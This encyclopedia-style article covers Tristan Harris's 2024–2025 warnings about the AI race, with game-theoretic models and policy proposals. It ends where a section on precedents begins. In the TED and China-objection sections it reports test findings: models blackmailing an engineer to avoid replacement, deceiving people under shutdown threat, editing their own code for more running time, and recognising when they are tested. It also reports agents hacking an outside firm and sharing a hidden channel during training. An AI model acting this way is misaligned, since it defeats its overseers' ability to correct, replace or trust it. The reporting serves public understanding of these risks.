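# Tristan Harris's public warnings about the AI race, 2024 to 2025

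## Who Tristan Harris is and where he made his case

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist and a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a San Francisco nonprofit that tries to align technology with people's interests. He became known as a critic of social media, but since 2023 he has warned mostly about artificial intelligence. In 2024 and 2025 he did so on television, at conferences and on several very popular podcasts. He argues that competition pushes AI companies and countries to build systems nobody can control, and that a safer course is still possible if enough people demand it.

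### The lesson from social media

Harris joined Google when it bought his startup, Apture, whose software let readers of a news site look things up without leaving the page. The publishers who used it cared only about whether it increased the time people spent on their sites, he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett in an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). At Google he joined the Gmail team, where an engineer casually suggested making phones buzz for every new email. In February 2013 Harris wrote a 141-slide presentation, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", which argued that Google, Apple and Facebook should feel an enormous responsibility for what smartphones do to people's days. He sent it to about 50 colleagues for comment. By his account, about 500 people had it open at once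 the next day, and Google kept him on as a "design ethicist" to work on the problem.

He left in December 2015 to campaign full time, at first under the name Time Well Spent, and in 2018 co-founded the Center with Randima Fernando and the interface designer Aza Raskin. The Center is small (17 staff in 2024) but has an unusually large audience. In a 2017 TED talk, Harris described how a handful of companies steer the attention of billions of people. *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which he and other former tech employees explain how platforms hook their users, reached 38 million households in its first month.

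Those years taught Harris to predict a technology's harms from the incentives of the company behind it. He often quotes the investor Charlie Munger, who said, "Show me the incentive and I will show you the outcome." A social media company earns more when people spend longer on the screen, so its software learns to show whatever keeps them scrolling, and outrage and compulsion do that well. The public can become angrier and more distracted without anyone at the company wanting it, because those results come with the higher engagement that the system is built to produce. Someone who knew the incentive in 2013 could therefore have roughly predicted the harms.

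In *The Narrow Path*, the published text of his second TED talk, Harris (2025) expresses the same idea as a contrast between the "possible" and the "probable". The possible is what a technology could do, such as social media giving everyone a voice and helping people connect. The probable is what the incentives behind it make likely, which for social media was addiction, division and distraction. He thinks people who discuss a new technology spend nearly all their time on the possible.

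The method predicts a general direction but little detail. In a conversation with the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Tristan Harris said that everything he and his colleagues had forecast about social media came true, but granted that they could foresee only the contours. This is his own assessment, and researchers still dispute how much of the rise in young people's anxiety social media caused. The method also depends on identifying the right incentive. Tristan Harris thinks AI companies are driven by more than money. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), an episode of its podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, he and Raskin told a listener that the companies are racing for technological dominance and that many of them do not yet make a profit.

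### "The AI Dilemma" and the vocabulary of the race

Harris came to worry about AI relatively late. He told Sam Harris that around 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, a movement that took the dangers of advanced AI seriously early on. He left frustrated because he thought they were worrying about a hypothetical runaway AI while a real one was already running social media feeds. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT launched, friends inside AI laboratories called to tell him that a large jump in capability was coming and that the race between the companies was out of control. They wanted his help in alerting the public. He and Raskin interviewed what he calls the top 100 people in AI and turned the results into a talk.

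They gave that talk, "The AI Dilemma", to a private gathering in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, according to the video description reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the talk's central comparison, which the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) summarises, social media was humanity's "first contact" with AI, and humanity lost. That AI was "curation AI", which only chose the next post to display. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the "second contact", or "creation AI", because they produce new text, images and code. Harris and Raskin derived the danger from three rules: a new technology creates a new class of responsibilities; if it confers power, it starts a race; and if nobody coordinates, the race ends in tragedy. They also cited a survey in which half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction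 from a failure to control AI, and likened it to boarding a plane whose engineers gave those odds. They argued for acting quickly because elections, journalism and teenagers' social lives had come to depend on social media before anyone regulated it, and they wanted rules for language models before the same thing happened again.

Some terms recur in nearly everything Harris has said since. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do essentially all the mental work a person can do, from writing code to planning a military campaign. In the race he describes, developers are competing to build it. *Race dynamics* occur when each developer takes risks it would rather avoid because it expects its rivals to take them. For example, a company that would like six more months of testing releases its system now because it expects a competitor to release first if it waits.

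*Recursive self-improvement* means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which speeds up further progress. Harris explained it to Bartlett by describing an ordinary laboratory, where a few thousand people read papers, think of an improvement, write the code and run the experiment. If software could do all of that, the laboratory could copy its researchers a hundred million times. He contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which can't invent better versions of themselves.

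### The record, 2024 and 2025

The Center for Humane Technology's *Press & Media* page has the fullest list of Harris's 2024 appearances. It begins with two podcast episodes in February, How I Built This' *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (2024), followed by an article in *The Economist* in May and a 20-minute talk in June for AI for Good, the United Nations' AI platform. Harris made several appearances in September, including one with Raskin on the 12th in Oprah Winfrey's prime-time special. ABC's *Watch 'AI and the Future of Us'* said they would take Winfrey through the risks of "powerful and superintelligent AI". The Center for Humane Technology's *Our AI Town Hall with Oprah Winfrey* (2026) described the segment as an introduction to "The AI Dilemma", so it mainly brought the 2023 argument to a far broader public.

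Over the next ten days Harris spoke on CNBC, on Fox News radio and television, and on programmes hosted by the conservative Glenn Beck and by Jen Psaki and Jon Favreau, who both worked in Democratic White Houses. Few campaigners get airtime across that political range. The titles of the CNBC and Fox radio interviews both include the demand that companies be legally liable for harm their AI does.

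In January 2025 Harris was in Munich for DLD, a technology conference. In DLD's *Why Tristan Harris Fears a “Race to Recklessness” in AI* (2025), he compares AI to a game of Jenga in which society adds impressive new blocks to the top of the tower by pulling them out of the foundations, so that anyone can make a video but nobody knows which videos are true. He had already used the phrase “race to recklessness” with the NBC anchor Lester Holt in *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences* in March 2023. Later in 2025 he appeared at TED, on two American late-night shows and on Bartlett's podcast, and he ended the year on GZERO World, the political scientist Ian Bremmer's public-affairs programme.

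| Date | Outlet and format | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 29 February 2024 | How I Built This, podcast in two parts | AI as a possible threat to the whole world, for a business audience |
| 12 September 2024 | Oprah Winfrey's special on ABC, television | Society had decades to make cars safer; AI allows no such time to adapt |
| 3 October 2024 | *The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart*, podcast | Digital technology as a danger to democracy, discussed with the journalist Ezra Klein |
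| 29 October 2024 | Fox News, television, and *The Brian Kilmeade Show*, radio | Chatbots that manipulate children |
| January 2025 | DLD Munich, conference talk and interview | A thousand dollars go into making AI more powerful for each one spent on safety or on defending society |
| 9 April 2025 | TED, Vancouver, talk | AI models that lie and scheme in tests |
| 1 August 2025 | *Real Time with Bill Maher*, television | The uncontrollability of AI, now in front of a late-night audience |
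| 6 October 2025 | *The Daily Show* with Jon Stewart, television | Unregulated AI as a danger to the workforce |
| 27 November 2025 | *The Diary of a CEO* with Steven Bartlett, podcast | A call for a mass public movement |
| December 2025 | GZERO World, television interview | The social media lesson as irony: "clearly we've learned all the lessons" |

### What changed over the two years

The biggest shift concerns control. In the 2023 talk "The AI Dilemma", Harris and Raskin discussed what people and companies would do with AI. They set aside what they called the "AGI apocalypse", in which AI surpasses humans, improves itself and carries out a badly worded wish with lethal results. Raskin called that concern real and significant, and Harris added that they were not describing systems with minds and goals of their own. The September 2024 interviews on liability took the same approach, since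 liability law applies to firms.

At TED in April 2025, Harris said that he used to be very sceptical when friends in the field worried about AIs "scheming, lying, or trying to escape", but that evidence from the previous few months had changed his mind. He named models that deceived people when told they would be shut down or replaced, models that cheated when they expected to lose a game, and models that tried to edit their own code to get more running time. These behaviours appeared in research settings, not ordinary use, so they are limited evidence of how models behave day to day. But they changed the structure of his case. Earlier in the talk he had been weighing who should hold AI's power, with chaos on one side and dystopia on the other. He then observed that this debate assumes someone can control that power.

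Harris changed his mind twice. The calls of January 2023 convinced him that AI was powerful enough to matter, and after the tests reported around the turn of 2025 he came to believe that it might not do what its makers intend. He still has his earlier worries. He told Bartlett's audience that they could be very concerned without accepting the "sci-fi level risks", and spent much of that interview on jobs, fraud and the effect of chatbots on teenagers.

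That last subject also became more prominent. An *AI companion* is a chatbot designed for an ongoing personal relationship with its user, and Harris thinks such products turn social media's race for attention into a race for attachment. The more a user confides, the better the chatbot can personalise its replies and the less likely the user is to switch to a rival. In the Bartlett interview he said that the Center's team had been expert advisers in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide and whose parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Raine had started by using ChatGPT for homework and gradually confided more in it. When he wrote that he wanted someone to notice his plans and stop him, Harris said, the reply encouraged him to keep the matter inside the chat. The descriptions of the Center's role and of the conversation are both Harris's own. He did not accuse OpenAI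 of intending any of this, and attributed the outcome to training that rewards intimacy.

Harris also came to think that more people had to act. He and Raskin first took their 2023 slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. At TED, Harris asked his listeners to act as part of humanity's "collective immune system" and talk others out of fatalism. In November 2025 he told Bartlett that safety rules and an agreement between the major powers would take "a massive public movement". He urged people to vote only for politicians who treat AI as a top-tier issue, and to send the video to the ten most powerful people they know.

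Harris was less definite about timing than the episode's title, which gives a two-year deadline. When Bartlett asked whether AGI was coming, Harris said yes, but that it was unclear how long it would take. He said most people in the industry expected it in two to ten years.

In his conversation with Sam Harris, published in April 2026, Tristan Harris promoted *The AI Doc*, a new documentary whose director is expecting a child and asks people in AI whether now is a good time to have one. He said it was inspired by *The Day After*, the 1983 television film that made Americans confront nuclear war. He hoped that seeing the danger from AI as clearly would lead people to change course.

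## How the race argument works

In 2023, Harris and Raskin's rule was that a technology that confers power starts a race, which ends in tragedy if nobody coordinates. By 2025, Harris had developed this rule into a longer argument about AI, meant to explain why people who fear a technology would hurry to build it, without assuming that anyone is wicked or stupid.

### From general intelligence to cut corners

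Harris's argument begins with the claim that advances in general intelligence, unlike those in other technologies, speed up every field at once. An advance in rocketry, he told his TED audience, does nothing for biotechnology. He borrowed the image of a country of geniuses in a data centre from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Harris said the Manhattan Project had about 50 Nobel-level scientists for five years or so, while the data centre might hold a million who never sleep.

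Whoever builds AGI first might therefore expect to lead in business, science and war together. In the Bartlett interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris compared AGI to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* and listed what its owner could do, from planning a campaign in Taiwan to beating every other trader on the stock market. He attributed this winner-takes-all view to the people running the companies and didn't try to prove it. The race argument depends heavily on this view, because there would be much less reason to race if a rival could catch up within months.

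Each developer also fears that someone worse will win. In the Center for Humane Technology's listener episode, Raskin gave the example of Anthropic. Amodei and others founded it because they thought OpenAI was not working safely enough, and this added another competitor. Harris cited Elon Musk, who he said had spent years calling AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, then decided after ChatGPT that he had no choice but to join in.

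Every other harm looks small compared with lasting subordination to such a rival. Harris listed lost jobs, energy prices, pollution, intellectual property disputes and teenage suicides, and said a company that believes in the prize will treat them as "acceptable collateral damage". Raskin added that lawsuits would deter a company interested only in profit, but not one pursuing a prize this big. His point is awkward for the Center, which campaigns for legal liability, because liability only deters companies that care about the penalties.

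Harris also described a short-term pressure, a loop in which an impressive model attracts users, users attract investors, the money buys chips and researchers, and the users' conversations help train the next model. Any delay sets a company back at every point in the loop, so it has a reason to cut testing even if AGI is far away. As evidence that companies do take shortcuts, Harris cited whistleblowers who gave up stock options worth millions to speak out, and weak safeguards on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race, also reports that several prominent safety researchers resigned in 2024, saying that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, so the resignations are evidence that companies sometimes overruled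 safety concerns, but not that they always do.

Automating AI research would further increase the pressure to race, because a small lead might then widen by itself. Harris thinks this is why all the companies concentrate on programming, and he told Bartlett that AI already wrote 70 to 90% of the code at the laboratories. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei likewise wrote that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Coding is only part of research, but that part was already being automated when Harris spoke.

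The last step of the argument concerns what developers believe about each other. In *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, the transcript of his TED talk, Harris (2025) described developers who each think that someone else will build AGI if they don't, and who know that the others think so too, which makes it rational to race as fast as possible. The belief that nobody can stop the race therefore helps to keep it going, and Harris told Bartlett that investors who share the belief make it even more true. He prefers to call stopping "difficult" rather than impossible. He asked whether the laws of physics would push AI into society even if literally no one on Earth wanted it. They obviously wouldn't, but this does little to show that the race can be stopped, because people can all dislike an outcome and still each have good reason to bring it about.

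### A two-developer game

A small game shows when that happens. It is an illustration, not Harris's own, and the payoffs are invented.

Two developers each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If at least one races, the winner builds AGI and has probability *p* of keeping control of it. When both race, each wins half the time. If the winner keeps control, it gets 5 and the loser gets 0. Otherwise, both get −10.

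If the rival holds back, racing yields 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 10. That beats the 3 from joint restraint only if *p* is above 13/15, or about 0.87. If the rival races, holding back yields −10(1 − *p*) and racing yields 2.5*p* − 10(1 − *p*), so racing is always better, by 2.5*p*. The disaster term is the same whether or not a developer races, because in this game staying out doesn't make the rival's AI any safer.

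| One developer's choice | Payoff at *p* = 0.9 | Payoff at *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, as the rival does | 3 | 3 |
| Races while the rival holds back | 3.5 | 2 |
| Holds back while the rival races | −1 | −2 |
| Races, as the rival does | 1.25 | 0 |

At *p* = 0.9, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers race and get 1.25 each instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At *p* = 0.8, both holding back (3 each) and both racing (0 each) are stable outcomes, because neither developer would gain by changing course alone. Which outcome they reach depends on whether they trust each other to hold back. With these payoffs, a developer should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below one in three.

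Harris's claim about inevitability is therefore right in the second case and wrong in the first. At 0.8, developers race because they expect others to, so a change in expectations would be enough to stop them. At 0.9, they would race even if they were certain everyone else had stopped. Harris's view that nobody can reliably control AI puts him in the more hopeful case.

Harris told Bartlett he had heard that a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies, faced with a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of utopia, said he would "clearly accelerate". The story is unverified, and Harris, who heard it second-hand, named nobody. Bartlett said a friend had told him almost the same thing about the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". He named nobody either, and both men may have heard about the same conversation.

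If the story is true, the co-founder's payoffs may differ from those in the table, where racing alone at 0.8 is worth less than joint restraint, or he may simply expect his rivals to race. Harris suggested that, while everyone knows they would lose a nuclear war, some people building AI would find consolation even in extinction, because they would have created the digital god that replaced humanity. In the game, if a developer counts losing control as a loss of less than 5 instead of 10, racing becomes the better choice at 0.8 whatever the rival does. Agreement would then be much harder to reach. But Harris's evidence about these motives is a friend's summary of private interviews, which outsiders cannot check.

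### Published models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this problem long before ChatGPT, as a race between *n* teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that value is 1 or more.

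Suppose *μ* is 1, so that the largest possible gap in ability counts for as much as dropping every precaution. Two teams with full enmity run a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. But if two teams with full enmity can see each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to cut safety.

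These results support Harris on the danger of adding competitors and treating them as enemies. They give less support to his hope that developers who see the danger clearly will choose differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams know exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, and they cut safety anyway. But these teams cannot choose to stop, and the researchers suggest that agreements could move them away from this outcome.

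*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) does let the players stop. Its players are states instead of companies, and they are deciding whether to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental work. In one example, the US government is 90% sure that it could control a superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. It goes ahead because a 10% risk of disaster is better than a 20% risk. If it were sure that China would hold back, it would have no reason to take the 10% risk. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

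They also argue that only a sudden leap in AI capability would give one state a decisive military advantage, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement or interfere in time. A sudden leap would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system. So anyone who defends racing by saying that the winner takes everything should also expect a lower *p*.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's calculation and each acts on its fear of coming second. In the two-developer game, the catastrophe cancels out only when the rival is already racing. The disagreement is about whether holding back would prevent a disaster or just leave someone else to cause it.

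In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that two competing states could either race or pause, depending on how bad each thinks a catastrophe would be. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe seems bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it seems less bad, they may need trust to pause, or the leader pauses while the laggard gambles on overtaking it, or both race. Both are most likely to race when they are almost level. The seven authors, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

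All of these models assume that the players calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play such a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move worth one step or an unsafe move worth one and a half. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60%, but they didn't find it. Willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict unsafe play either. Looking through the data afterwards, they found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe move when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it.

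This finding fits Harris's picture of people who take risks because of their rivals and not because they enjoy risk. But it is exploratory and comes from a game in which each player risked only a private loss, so it is weak evidence of how anyone would behave with everyone's life at stake.

### "China will build it anyway"

When Bartlett raised the usual objection, that China will get to AGI first if America slows down, Harris answered that people who say this switch between two kinds of AI without noticing. They want to slow down because the AI that companies are building is uncontrollable, but then they imagine China going ahead and getting a controllable AI that it can use to dominate everybody else. Nobody knows how to build a controllable one, so China would get the same uncontrollable AI that America would. Harris thinks the Chinese Communist Party, which cares about survival and control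 above all, wants that no more than Americans do.

The race argument depends on how uncontrollable AI models really are. Harris's main evidence was a 2025 Anthropic study, "Agentic Misalignment", which tested 16 models from different developers in simulated workplaces. In the best-known test, which Nolan (2025) describes in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 model access to a fictional company's emails. These showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. In the same test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

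Harris gave the range as 79 to 96%, which agrees with Nolan, though he guessed that xAI's model had one of the highest rates when it had one of the lowest. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* gives a wider range, 65 to 96%. Harris's remark that the AI "will independently come up with the strategy" is a bigger problem. The researchers didn't tell the models to blackmail anyone, but they put the affair in the emails and left Claude Opus 4 with essentially two options, blackmail or replacement. They wrote that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". They called a more extreme test, in which most models let an executive die, "extremely contrived", and noted that real deployments usually give a model other options.

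So the percentages don't measure how often a model would blackmail a real employer. The similarity between developers matters more for the China argument, because a Chinese model behaved much like the American ones, as Harris would expect if nobody has solved the problem.

Later evidence is mixed. In the listener episode, Harris said Anthropic's Claude 4.5 blackmailed less often in such tests but was also better at recognising when it was being tested. The improvement might be real, or the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests.

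The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss as artificial, because the harm reached outside systems and no researcher had scripted it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts how OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models in training had for months had access to what amounted to a shared message board. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. These systems still mostly do what people ask, so "uncontrollable" is too strong a word for them, and "not reliably controllable", which Harris also uses, is about right.

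Harris's reply to the China objection gives both countries a good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't give a government that expects China to race regardless a reason to stop. In the two-developer game, racing beats holding back against a racing rival at any *p* above zero, so that government could accept everything Harris says about control and still race. Holding back alone makes sense only if a second racer makes the first one more reckless, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If one developer racing alone would keep control with probability 0.8, and competition cut that to less than 0.64, dropping out would be better even against a rival who carried on. Nobody knows the real numbers. Harris doesn't ask America to stop alone, and told Bartlett that he saw no way out without some agreement between the leading powers.

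### The race in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back work on tools for slowing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's response, which accepted that the world may at some point need to pace AI's progress. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of knowingly gambling with human lives. Amodei then called for a collective effort to slow down, according to Fox News Radio's *Extra* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed him.

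TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies* (2026) reports that when Harris was asked why anyone should believe the heads of these companies, he said new evidence and tests had frightened them and their scientists. He thought pressure from the public and Congress could bring these men together, even though they hate losing to one another. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized the legislation Amodei proposed in November as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

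The calls are good evidence for part of Harris's argument, because they come from people who say they would rather go slower but who had kept racing until then. They don't show whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, since in both each player would prefer that everyone slowed down together. Telling the two apart would require seeing what a company did once it was confident that its rivals had stopped.

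Anthropic did slightly more than talk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He said no incident had prompted the delay. This counts against the strongest version of Harris's claim, that competition forces every company to take as many shortcuts as it can. But it was a small step by a company near the front of the race, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued.

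Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, modelled a six-week delay at one company in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so it was always likely to find such a delay too short. But the estimate is consistent with what Harris had told a listener the year before, that even if one company became completely convinced of the danger and changed all its practices, the others would still be racing.

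## The narrow path and the precedents for it

Since one company can't stop the race by holding back, Harris wants all the companies to change what they do at the same time. He starts by asking who should hold AI's power, and thinks both of the usual answers end badly.

### Let It Rip and Lock It Down

In his TED talk, Harris drew a graph with two axes. The horizontal axis, "Let It Rip," represents AI's power spreading to individuals, businesses and poorer countries as companies publish their models for anyone to download and governments deregulate. Every 16-year-old can get the latest model from GitHub, and a developing country can train its own AI on its own language and culture. Harris considers these real benefits. But the same models reach fraudsters, hackers and people who want to make biological weapons, and nobody is accountable for what they do. He expects enough deepfakes, scams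 and attacks on infrastructure to cause chaos. Mistakes in this direction are hard to undo because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Lock It Down, the vertical axis, limits powerful AI to a few trusted companies or states and regulates it heavily, much as governments treat defence contractors and dangerous biology laboratories. Harris asked his audience whom they would trust with a million times more power than anyone else. He described one route to dystopia on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, in March 2026. AI can describe every image and summarise every phone call, he said, which would make the total surveillance of Orwell's *1984* practical.

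He also gave Bartlett an economic argument. Factory workers could win better conditions by striking because the factories needed them. A government that gets nearly all its income from AI companies needs its citizens much less, so Harris called the present a "use it or lose it" moment for ordinary people's political power. This argument is stronger because it doesn't require a ruler who sets out to oppress anyone.

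A country can face both dangers at once, although they look like alternatives on the graph. If a few companies own the best models and anyone can download slightly weaker ones, the country may get both the fraud and the concentrated wealth.

### What the narrow path adds

On Harris's narrow path, AI's power is "matched with responsibility at every level". In Munich, according to DLD, he compared this to construction, where developers take more care because they are liable if something goes wrong. He told Bartlett that the path must preserve checks on power, and that each new power calls for a new right. Nobody needed a right to be forgotten until computers could store everything, or a right to their own likeness until AI could copy a voice from three seconds of speech.

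Harris's narrow path is more a standard for judging policies than a policy. He didn't say how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous to publish, who would decide, or how to keep the deciders from gaining the power he fears. He was slightly more specific with Hagens. Asked what was new, he joked that the Center had closed because it had solved everything, and the solutions he imagined included a US–China agreement, red lines and limits on decentralising AI. Someone has to enforce such limits, so this version of the path is closer to Lock It Down than to the middle.

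Responsibility also does little good if nobody can control the AI. A court can punish a developer after a disaster, but the responsible choice would have been not to build the system.

Others had described similar paths. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes about threats to civilisation and has been a guest on Harris's podcast, argues that powerful technology pulls societies towards either catastrophe or oppressive control, and calls the alternative a "third attractor". Harris's scheme is nearly the same. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where a strong state and a strong society keep each other in check. Harris credits neither idea in the published text of his talk, and the resemblance alone doesn't prove he borrowed either.

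*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, is a different proposal with a similar name. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years through national licensing and new international institutions. Harris lists another ControlAI page as a resource below his talk, but he does not propose such a ban in the talk.

### From clarity to coordination

Harris thinks the narrow path opens when private worry becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and everyone knows that everyone knows it. Suppose the heads of five AI companies would all like to slow down, but each thinks the other four wouldn't, so all five keep racing. If they all say publicly that they would like to slow down, each has a reason to expect restraint from the rest, even though none of them has learned anything new about AI. Harris said that once everyone knows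 that everyone knows the current path is "insane", it is rational to look for another, "even if we don't know what it is yet".

This is why he puts faith in films and widely shared interviews. He credited *The Day After*, which also aired on Soviet television, with helping to create the conditions for Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to sign what he called the first arms control talks. But the United States and the Soviet Union had signed their first agreement limiting strategic weapons in 1972, 11 years before the film came out.

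In the two-developer game, common knowledge is enough only if each developer would rather hold back once it trusts the other to do so. The game also leaves out disagreement about remedies. Someone who fears monopolies and someone who fears terrorists can both call the present course insane and want opposite laws. In March 2026 the Center, ControlAI, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Such a broad coalition is good evidence that the alarm is shared, but much weaker evidence that its members would agree on where to draw the line between chaos and dystopia.

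### The measures

Harris proposed most of his concrete measures in the TED talk and the Bartlett interview.

| Problem | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots make children emotionally dependent | Restrict manipulative AI companions; offer tutors that don't pose as friends | Leaves the race to AGI alone |
| Companies don't pay for the harm they cause | Product liability | Weak against a company that values AGI above any penalty |
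| Employees lose valuable stock options if they speak out | Stronger whistleblower protection | Reveals only what employees know |
| Governments can't see what laboratories are building | Mandatory testing, common safety standards and transparency | Models may behave better when they recognise a test |
| Nobody knows how to control AGI reliably | Build narrow AI for farming, manufacturing and education instead | Companies that want AGI won't switch by choice |
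| Rival countries don't trust each other to hold back | A US–China agreement, with monitoring of computing power | The same chips also run ordinary services |

A single country can pass rules on AI companions, liability and whistleblowers by itself, and Harris called some of these steps "simple" and "uncontroversial". They would reduce particular harms but would not stop the race, which worries him most. Giving up AGI in favor of narrow AI would end the race, but only if rivals did the same.

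Transparency connects the two groups. Harris wants governments to know what is happening inside the laboratories before AI can improve itself, so that they have the information they need to negotiate a treaty. For enforcement, he compared advanced chips to uranium because a country needs a great many of them to build the most powerful AI, so inspectors could track them. In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he also mentioned zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A company might use one to show that it had kept a training run below an agreed size without handing over its code. Harris acknowledged that such a system is hard to build and said people were working on it.

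### How liability would change a company's choice

The Center for Humane Technology's 2024 liability proposal, *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, covers only "inherently dangerous" AI, which includes the most capable general models and any system used for high-risk purposes such as medical devices, hiring or critical infrastructure. The developer of such a system would count as a product manufacturer. An injured person could win by showing that an unsafe design, or the lack of an adequate warning, probably caused the harm. A design would be unsafe if, at the time of release, the likelihood and seriousness of the harm outweighed the burden of a safer design, including any loss of usefulness.

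For example, suppose a chatbot will do $50 million of harm, and a safer design that prevents all of it would cost the developer $20 million. (These figures are invented.) If victims can't sue successfully, the developer saves $20 million by leaving the chatbot as it is. If victims can expect to recover half of their losses, the developer faces $25 million in damages and will choose the safer design. It will do so whenever victims can expect to recover more than 40% of their losses.

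The Center also offers some protection to developers that test their systems to a federal standard, reduce the risks "to the extent possible" and publish an AI Data Sheet. These developers are presumed to have acted reasonably unless the victim proves otherwise. The sheet, modelled on those for hazardous chemicals, lists the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and test results.

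This protection could weaken the incentive. If testing and paperwork cost $3 million and the presumption cuts victims' expected recovery from 50% to 20%, the developer expects to pay $13 million in total. That is less than the $20 million a safer design would cost, so the harm continues. The requirement to reduce risks is meant to prevent this, but it works only if courts read "to the extent possible" strictly.

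The Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* goes further and asserts that consumers harmed by AI now have "no meaningful legal recourse". The framework's own wording, that existing law leaves "significant uncertainties", is more accurate, since the Raine family could at least sue. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects tort law to be the main means of governing frontier AI while regulation in advance remains weak. An essay in Lawfare objects that product liability focuses on unsafe features and not enough on the people who made the decisions.

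Liability works better for companion chatbots than for AGI, for the reason Raskin gave about lawsuits and the size of the prize. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the possible harm exceeds the company's assets, as it would in a catastrophe.

### Testing the precedents

Harris responds to the claim that coordination is impossible by listing cases in which countries managed it. Some of these cases support him much more than others.

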